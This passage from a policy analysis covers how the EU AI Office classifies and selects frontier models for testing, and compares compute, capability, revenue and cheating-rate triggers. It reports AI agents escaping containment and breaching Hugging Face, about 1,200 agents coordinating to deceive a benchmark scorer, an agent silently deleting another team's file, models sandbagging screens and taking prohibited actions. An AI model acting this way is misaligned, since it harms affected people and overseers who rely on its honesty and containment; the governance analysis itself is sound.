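If a company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, and that model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Oddly, when the original model is above the threshold, this limit is stricter than the one for a company that knows the original compute.

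A company that passes the limit when modifying a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take on the duties for the new version. A modification could apparently also push a model over the threshold. For example, a company that trained the 100-billion-parameter model with another 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP would pass the one-third limit. The compute used to train the original model also counts, so the new total would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

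When it published the guidelines, the Commission expected few modifications to meet the one-third test. Some dangerous modifications also fall below the threshold. Training an open-weight model to ignore its safeguards, for example, takes very little compute, so someone who does this would not normally become a provider under the test. However, the one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission could still argue that removing the safeguards significantly changed the systemic risk.

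### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP. They come from 12 developers, with eight models from OpenAI, six from Google and five from Anthropic. The other developers include Meta, Mistral, xAI and Nvidia, three Chinese companies (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI thinks another 22 models are probably below that threshold but can't confidently rule them out.

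These figures are a minimum, because the newest models on the list date from mid-2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030 in its central scenario. Its more cautious scenario had about 10 by 2027, and its more aggressive one had about 80. All of these models would exceed the EU's lower threshold, as would many others.

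The estimates for individual models are often rough. Epoch AI considers only nine of the 33 estimates precise, and none of those nine is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which publish little about their training. For some models, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

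Epoch AI's count also differs from the number of models with duties under EU law. It lists OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o separately, but the Commission would treat them as one model if both came from the same initial training run. The list also includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when Epoch AI added it. Most of the other models were on sale before August 2025, and providers of any that were available in the EU by then have until August 2027 to comply.

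Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. For now, outsiders trying to work out which models are on it have to rely on estimates like Epoch AI's and on general descriptions. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as developers of the kinds of models the new rules would cover, but did not say which of their models were in the systemic-risk class.

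The Commission may well know much more than the public, since providers have to send it their compute figures. But without a public list, researchers can't check whether a powerful new model is missing from the class, or whether a provider has persuaded the Commission to remove a model.

### What happens after classification

Once a model is classified, its provider must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice or by demonstrating that it uses other adequate means.

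None of these steps requires the AI Office to test the model. The company can run the evaluations itself and doesn't need the Office's approval before launch, so a model can go through the whole procedure and reach customers without any government body having examined it.

The Office took its first formal enforcement step on 24 August 2026, when it sent written requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers whose models were classified as having systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. The Office can also run its own evaluations, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, but it still has to judge from the providers' answers which models to evaluate.

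## How the AI Office decides which models to examine

The AI Office learns from a notification that a model exists and roughly how much compute its provider used, but little about how dangerous the model is. To learn more, officials can read the provider's reports, talk to its staff and send formal questions. If they are still not satisfied, they can demand access to the model, so in practice the Office chooses which models to examine by deciding when the provider's information is not enough.

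### Reports and compliance dialogues

Most of the relevant providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to the European Commission. A signatory writes a framework explaining how it will assess and limit systemic risks. It then writes a report on each model, with the evaluation results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It gives this report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The Office may therefore not receive the fullest account of a model's risks until launch day, even if it has known about the model for months.

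Before then, officials can question the company in technical compliance dialogues, which the Office calls its first tool of choice. It has held these dialogues since 2025, when the providers' duties began, and said it would, if anything, hold more once it had formal powers. The dialogues are private, so outsiders don't know which models officials asked about or whether a company changed a model as a result. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative.

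### Requests for information

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the documents providers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, then fine the company if it still doesn't answer, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes.

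The Commission sent its first requests in late August. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them, but probably fewer had to answer questions about safety. Euractiv, which interviewed the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, links the figure to questions about copyright. Virkkunen said some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety and security, but she did not name them.

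She said the Commission wanted to know how these developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission also asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

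Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers did not receive a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A formal request is therefore a poor guide to which models worry officials most, since it may only mean that officials knew less about the company.

The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and a similar incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected and explain what they had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming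 technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

In the best-documented cases, the Office looked more closely at a company because of a publicly known incident, rather than because of its models' compute or benchmark scores. It does not seem to have treated all such incidents alike. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose models had been involved in hacking incidents, but public accounts of the later questions name only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission does not publish a list of the companies it questions, so it may have questioned Meta as well.

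### The two legal grounds for an evaluation

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but doesn't need the Board's approval. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation.

The Act allows the AI Office to examine a general-purpose model on two grounds. The first is to check whether a provider is complying with the Act when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. This applies to any general-purpose model, including those below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but the Office must formally request information first. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level. This applies only to models with systemic risk, and the Office does not have to request information first. The Act mentions an alert from the Scientific Panel as a particular reason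 to begin such an investigation, but the Office can also act without one.

The second ground matters most when a company's answers are complete and convincing but wrong. If the Office relied only on the first, a provider with well-written documents could avoid an evaluation more easily than one with a safer model but poor paperwork. In an open letter that Uuk describes, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

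Article 92 leaves the order of evaluations to the Office, which doesn't have to start with the most capable models. The Office also doesn't have to evaluate a model even when one of the grounds applies. Before requesting access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the provider's internal testing and safeguards. The request must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

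### Complaints, whistleblowers and the Scientific Panel

The Office also relies on others to report problems. It has opened three channels for these reports, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Members of the public can complain about AI systems that the Office supervises, including chatbots offered by the company that made the underlying model. People who work with a provider can report suspected violations securely through a whistleblower tool. Downstream providers, which are companies that build products on someone else's model, have their own channel.

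The downstream channel covers both the duties of all general-purpose model providers and the extra duties for systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Downstream companies may notice that a model behaves differently from its documentation, but usually only once they can use it. The public also mostly sees released products. The whistleblower tool is therefore the most likely of the three channels to alert the Office to an unreleased model that its developer has described misleadingly or failed to notify the Office about.

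None of these reports is a separate legal ground for an evaluation. An employee's warning could lead the Office to request information from the developer, or give it reason to investigate a systemic risk directly. The Commission has not published how many reports it has received or whether any led to a request for information.

The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, has a more formal role. It can adopt a qualified alert by simple majority, and the alert has to identify the provider and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. A third of the members can authorise a step toward requesting information from a provider, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

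The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about the summer's incidents, models that are hard to monitor, and self-improving AI systems. It then contributed questions to the requests for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Those questions are the panel's only known enforcement work so far, and the Commission's account of its November meeting does not mention a qualified alert.

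### Access to a model and the use of outside experts

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out what access the Commission can demand when it evaluates a model. It can ask for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to the model, or for the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have, and the regulation does not limit it to that.

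Access must suit the evaluation's purpose, so the Commission cannot demand a provider's weights for a check that needs only an API. The provider must not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the tests. The Commission can specify a minimum speed and processing capacity, which matters for long agent tests. It may also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the provider can't learn the test questions and train later models on them.

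These formal powers go well beyond what UK AISI and CAISI can insist on. The regulation's wording on internal access and technical limits would probably let the Commission ask for a version with the product's filters turned off, although the regulation does not expressly mention models without safeguards. Asking for a variant the company hasn't trained, such as one that never learned to refuse requests, would be harder to justify.

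The Commission can also appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list based on such a call, or under EU procurement rules. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months.

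That could greatly reduce the number of eligible experts, because the people who know most about testing frontier models often work for the companies that develop them. Irregular, for example, ran the cyber evaluation in which Meta's model escaped. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such contracts but does not automatically exclude experts who have them. A provider can object to an expert, but the objection can end the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

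### The wait for Mythos

In spring 2026 the Commission spent weeks seeking access to Mythos Preview, which UK AISI had already tested, but it did not yet have the power to demand access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen to warn that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new AI hacking tools. They wanted the cybersecurity agency ENISA to get access. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice, according to The Next Web.

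Anthropic agreed in principle in June to let ENISA test its model. Virkkunen said that from August, requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory" (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). By September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a newer model than the one the Commission had first asked about, alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

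Anthropic may not have been responsible for the whole delay. The US Commerce Department's order kept Mythos 5 from foreign nationals for almost three weeks in June, so Anthropic could hardly have given it to a European agency then. The order does not account for the rest of the delay, which was about two months before the agreement and more than two months after the order ended.

The episode shows how weak the EU's position was without enforcement powers. It is less clear how much those powers have helped since. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 about five weeks after the powers took effect, and to Astra within days of its release. This may mean companies now prefer to cooperate before the Commission issues a formal demand, but OpenAI had other reasons to act quickly, including the Hugging Face breach and its own warning about Astra's cyber capabilities. The Commission has not said whether political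 pressure led to the agreement with Anthropic.

ENISA's work also differs from an evaluation by the AI Office. ENISA is a separate agency, and it got access to Mythos through a voluntary arrangement. Its tests may reveal a lot about hacking but probably little about biological risks. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, so outsiders don't know whether the safeguards were on.

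These tests also did not take place before release in the usual sense. OpenAI had already launched Astra when ENISA received it. Selected users already had Mythos 5, although Anthropic had never made it generally available.

### Whether the Act reaches an unreleased model

Even if the Commission had held its powers in April, Anthropic could have argued that they did not apply to a model it had not put on the EU market. The Act partly supports this narrow reading. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. On this reading, the Office can learn about a future model through a notification but cannot demand access until the model is released.

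The summer's incidents have made this a practical dispute, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when its agents escaped. Constantin reported in October that lawyers say the research exemption puts such testing outside the Act. But according to the headline of an article that Euractiv links to, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. This suggests that the company did not rely on the exemption at that point, though it may have reported the breach as a precaution without accepting that it had to.

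The wide reading starts from duties that apply before release. A provider must notify the Commission while a model is still in development, and Article 55 requires it to assess risks that may stem from the model's development as well as its sale and use. The implementing regulation also allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the Commission finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. A power to block a release would make little sense if officials could not examine the model first. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the new powers as including evaluation before release.

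Virkkunen has said that the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). This political assurance does not explain how the Commission would get around the exemption. The interim measures don't settle the matter either, because an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act it is based on. Even under the narrow reading, the Commission could use the power to keep a model from being "made available" to stop further supply of a model already on sale.

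The 2025 paper *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* warns that the Act can still cover some research despite the exemption. Article 2(8), for example, does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that an agent attacking real companies over the internet was operating in such conditions. But the Act defines this kind of testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an accidental escape well.

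If a company has notified officials of a model and plans to sell it in the EU, the wide reading seems stronger, because early notification would achieve much less if officials could not examine the model until customers could use it. The narrow reading seems stronger for a model that a company keeps for its own research, since the exemption was written for that situation. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, and it has not yet had a case on it.

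The Commission may often be able to avoid the question. Its guidelines treat all versions built from the same large training run as one model, so it could argue that an unreleased version of a model already on the market is on the market too. A limited release may also count, because EU law treats supplying a product for commercial use as making it available, even if it is free. Anthropic may therefore have put Mythos Preview on the EU market if it gave access to even a few European companies. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission declined in September to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

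The Commission could also penalise a provider for inadequate risk assessment without examining the unreleased model. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the Commission's thinking said the summer's incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Penalties could make companies more careful in their own testing, but they wouldn't give officials an independent measurement of what a model can do.

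### Whether the Office tests models before release

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation of any model, released or unreleased. Stanciuc reported that, according to a spokesperson, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. It was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or January. Such proceedings can lead to fines, but the Commission can evaluate a model without opening them.

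The AI Office seems unlikely to have carried out an evaluation without announcing it, because it publicised its first information requests within days and has been under pressure to show that it is enforcing the law. The civil society groups behind the open letter urged it to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

The Office has not published criteria for choosing models to evaluate, not even general ones like UK AISI's. The only signs of its priorities are the subjects it raises. Its first requests focused on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The Scientific Panel is starting to work on evaluation methods, cyber risks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These subjects show which dangers officials are thinking about, but not which company's next model they would examine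 first.

The Office is also still working out how to run the most thorough kind of examination. In January 2027 it will hold a workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether their work should be continuous or periodic, what they should be allowed to publish, and what access they should have, including to models the company uses only internally. The Office could run simpler tests through an API without waiting for the answers.

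On the public evidence, the AI Office does not test models before release. It can question a provider about a model that is still in development, but it relies on the provider's own tests to learn what the model can do. To run its own tests before release, the Office would first have to consult the Board, write a reasoned request and give the provider time to arrange access. If it waited for the provider's full report under the Code, the model might already be on sale. It would therefore have to choose models soon after notification, when training may not have finished and nobody has yet measured what the model can do.

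## How well the triggers identify dangerous models

To choose which models to test before release, officials need a selection trigger, a fact about the model or its developer that they can learn before any full test. The main candidates are training compute, capability, company size, and how a model behaves in tests.

Officials who rely on a trigger can miss a dangerous model or test a harmless one. Testing a harmless model keeps specialists from examining another model, but missing a dangerous one is usually worse and harder to notice.

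Nobody knows how often the existing triggers miss dangerous models. To find out, an institute would have to take a random sample of the models its trigger did not flag and test them as thoroughly as the ones it did. None of the three government bodies appears to have published results from such testing, so the evidence is indirect. It comes mostly from studies of how closely each trigger corresponds to what models can do.

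### The case for training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest early defence of compute as a trigger, largely on practical grounds. Developers can estimate the compute before a training run begins, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm the amount without seeing the model's design or data. A developer also can't cut compute much without making the model worse, whereas it could lower the model's score on a particular benchmark with little loss of overall capability.

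*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) raises doubts about how accurately compute can be measured, because companies do not necessarily keep exact records of the compute used for each model, and a developer could claim that it spread the compute across several models or wasted much of it. These uncertainties could matter for a model near the threshold, but a developer would struggle to explain away a run that used ten times the threshold amount.

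Training compute also tracks a developer's spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and most start-ups.

Compute is an indirect measure of danger. Models trained with more compute tend to predict text better, better predictors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can usually do more harm. Each of these correlations is imperfect. If each were 0.8, for example, and compute affected risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

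Heim and Koessler therefore wanted regulators to use compute mainly to identify which models developers should report to them and evaluate. Most of the safeguards would then depend on the results of those evaluations. They compared this with American environmental regulation, in which officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does.

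Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argues that a new danger would probably appear first in the largest training runs, because the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. If so, compute could identify the first model with a dangerous ability, even if it is a poor guide to danger in general.

### How a fixed compute threshold loses accuracy

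Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed out that neither President Biden's 2023 order, which set its threshold at 10^26, nor the EU's AI Act had justified its number. She also showed that small models often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

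That comparison is weaker evidence against using compute as a trigger than the parameter counts suggest, because compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, the totals are about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama, the better model, still used only about a fifth as much compute as Falcon.

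GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks even though OpenAI likely trained it with less compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An official who ranked the two by compute would have put the weaker model first. Both were probably above the EU's threshold, however, so the example is stronger evidence against using compute to rank models than against using it as a cutoff.

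Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* a year, a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP comes within reach of a 10^25 FLOP run after

*t* = ln 10 / ln *g* years

Estimates of *g* differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that put it between about two and six, which gives a delay of 1.3 to 3.3 years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from three to 60, which give a delay of less than seven months to two years. The median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is about ten, which gives a delay of one year, but the individual estimates run from two to 400, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

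Small developers may benefit less from this progress than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes, the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more at larger scales, so a company training well below the threshold would catch up more slowly, and a compute trigger would be less likely to miss a dangerous model. But this evidence is partly extrapolated, and it covers only initial training, not the ways a developer can gain ability from an existing model.

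Distillation is the most direct of these because the EU's total leaves out the compute used to train the parent model. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the Act could still cover the smaller model because of its capabilities. But officials would first have to notice the smaller model.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined several such gaps and still thought the thresholds worth repairing, because compute makes it easy to identify potentially dangerous models in advance. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises their finding that a developer can build a frontier-level model below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model it has already trained, or using unusually large amounts of compute when the model answers.

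Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several general measures. Models of that size are often below the EU threshold, since one with 30 billion parameters would have to process more than 55 trillion tokens in training to reach it. A compute trigger could therefore flag the first model with a dangerous ability but miss a smaller, downloadable model with the same ability a year later.

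Users can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass, but might take only 10^24 with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help as much as multiplying training compute by five to 20. At 20 times, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with twice the EU threshold.

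Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, thinks that using more computing to run models could break the whole approach of compute thresholds. But he also says the gains often level off, so someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual computing might not be able to make good use of most of it. Counting this computing toward the threshold would be awkward, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model and a developer cannot report it before release.

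Heavy use is also getting cheaper. In Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

A reassuring test result can quickly go out of date as models become cheaper to run. At the average rate of decline, an attack that needs $10,000 worth of model use today would cost about $770 in a year and $60 in two years. Roodman and Bye measured mathematics, science and games, however, so the cost of hacking may fall at a different speed. Their figures also cover only the cost of running models, so they do not show that training an equally good model takes 13 times less compute.

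A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, including 81 that will have passed 10^26. Many will be well behind the leading models. Reaching the threshold also takes less money over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

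Better algorithms are a reason for regulators to lower the compute threshold, but the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler concede that the right direction isn't obvious. Lowering the threshold misses fewer dangerous models but wastes more tests on safe ones, and raising it does the reverse.

### Testing a model to decide whether to test it

A capability trigger avoids most of these problems because it depends on what a model can do, however its developer trained it. But officials have to test a model to learn whether they should test it, as they do with the NSA's classified cyber threshold. In 2024, Heim and Koessler rejected capability tests as a first filter because regulators need something they can measure easily and early.

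The circularity matters much less if the first test takes far less work than the full one. Suppose five of 100 new models are dangerous, and a quick screening test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the others. On average, it flags 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones. Specialists then have to study 14 models instead of 100, but they miss one in ten of the dangerous ones.

An institute could make the screen more cautious so that it flagged, for example, 98% of the dangerous models but also 30% of the harmless ones. Specialists would then have about 33 models to study, more than double their previous workload, and would catch, on average, 0.4 more dangerous models. The extra work could be worthwhile for a biological weapons risk and excessive for a risk of minor fraud.

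These figures are invented, and real screens may have errors that changing the pass mark cannot fix. For example, a model that deliberately underperforms could pass every screening test, and UK AISI's three-tier system might then never send it to the specialists.

Officials can also forecast a model's abilities from those of earlier models, before they have anything to test. A new model is usually at least as capable as the same developer's last one, so a government that has just found serious hacking skill in one model has good reason to ask to test the next one. Hooker considers the record of such predictions poor. Researchers can often predict a model's overall error rate from its compute but have had much less success predicting when a particular ability will appear.

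Part of the difficulty is that a steady improvement can look like a sudden jump when a test rewards only complete success, as Heim and Koessler note. UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, for instance, has 32 steps. If a model had the same independent chance of success at every step, raising that chance from 90% to 95% to 99% would raise its chance of completing the attack from 3% to 19% to 72%.

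An evaluator who recorded only completed attacks would see a nearly harmless model followed by a dangerous one. Also recording how many steps each model completed would give earlier warning. The forecast would still be rough, because real steps differ in difficulty and one impossible step can stop a model that handles all the others.

Each field also needs its own forecast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many tests into a single scale, which makes it easier to compare models over time. But a single score would have hidden that Muse Spark 1.1 was weak at hacking but strong at virology.

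Officials can forecast how dangerous a model will be from the developer's record alone. This is useful for models from OpenAI or Anthropic, but nearly useless when a company is releasing its first serious model. To screen a model, officials need access to it, which they may not get before release.

### Revenue and spending

California and New York base their triggers partly on company size. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of these models face the law's heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

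The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, used a spending test. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train the models it covered, which were those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, including a $500 million revenue test.

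Neither law has the government test models, so they provide evidence about which companies a size trigger covers but not about what testers would find. Officials can know a company's revenue before it starts training a model, and a large company can hardly hide it. Legislators also wanted to spare small companies the cost of compliance, a reason unrelated to danger.

Revenue measures how well a company sells its products, which is only loosely related to whether its models have dangerous abilities. Meta had far more revenue in 2025 than OpenAI or Anthropic, but its Muse Spark 1.1 was much worse at hacking than their models. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing could train the most capable model in the world and stay below the revenue threshold.

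New York's original test would have covered that laboratory, but over time developers can train increasingly capable models without reaching a fixed spending threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024. If the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, the same sum would now buy about twice as much, and better algorithms would get more capability from each operation.

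The original bill also covered a model distilled from a frontier model, but only if the distilled model's computing cost exceeded $5 million. At the same 2024 prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the bill would have covered some distilled models below the EU threshold.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan went further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposing to regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI instead of particular models or uses. A company's security, research and internal use of AI can create risks that can't be identified from any single model's characteristics. The trigger could be the company's spending on AI research and development, which would still work if developers shifted their computing from initial training to other methods.

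The argument for attaching duties to the company is strong for internal deployment. Such a duty would have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, whether or not OpenAI planned to sell the model. The argument is weaker for choosing which models to test. Testers who selected OpenAI would still have to choose among its models, including many minor updates, and they would miss a dangerous model from a small company.

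### Cheating as a warning sign

Officials could also choose models by their behavior, which capability tests reveal little about. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security start-up Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

This kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, means meeting the literal terms of a task or its scoring system without properly doing the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

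The 20 models' cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% to 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, 16.6% to 44.1% for the four open-weight models, and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

More capable models did not always cheat more. Some of the most capable models on the market were among those that cheated least, and Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as its predecessor, Opus 5, whose rate was 14.1%. Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is too wide a range to rank models with similar rates, but the gap between 4% and 50% is not in doubt.

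Evidence from two sources suggests that cheating is related to danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been trying to beat a cybersecurity benchmark, and Faisal reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive its automatic scorer. He also reports that, in Anthropic research from August, models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

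An institute that chose models by their cheating rate would also have to consider how much damage each model could do when it cheated and how much it was used. By rate alone, the institute would start with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 and leave GPT-6.2 Astra until last, which would be a mistake if Astra could do much more damage when it cheated. The amount of use matters because a model that cheats in 0.8% of a million tasks does so 8,000 times, while one that cheats in 50% of a thousand tasks does so 500 times.

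UK AISI has warned that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models may find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. In the institute's cyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway.

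A model that hid its cheating better would also have a lower measured rate. To find cheating in its cyber tests, the AI Security Institute had a language model read each agent's reasoning and actions. It checked this monitor against examples that people had found, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST also describes its cheating figures as what its current tool detected, not as absolute claims about any model. A trigger based on detected cheating could therefore be least reliable for the models that hide it best.

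The choice of test matters as well. Another Gray Swan test measures whether hidden instructions in documents or web pages can hijack an agent. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on it. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and keeps the test items private, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A government could reasonably use the results to decide which models to look at, but it should repeat the tests behind the important results itself.

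Gray Swan tests new models as developers release them, so the tracker has no results to help officials choose between unreleased models. Officials could use the rate for a developer's previous model as a forecast, but the drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that this would often be misleading, because a developer can change a model's behaviour a great deal between versions.

### Four triggers applied to five models

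The differences are easier to see when all four triggers face the same models. Suppose that officials have to choose among these five:

- A leading company has trained a closed model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and it is very good at hacking.
- Another large company has trained a chatbot with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that is well behind the leaders and has no unusual abilities.
- A new laboratory with rich investors and almost no revenue has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP that matches the leaders.
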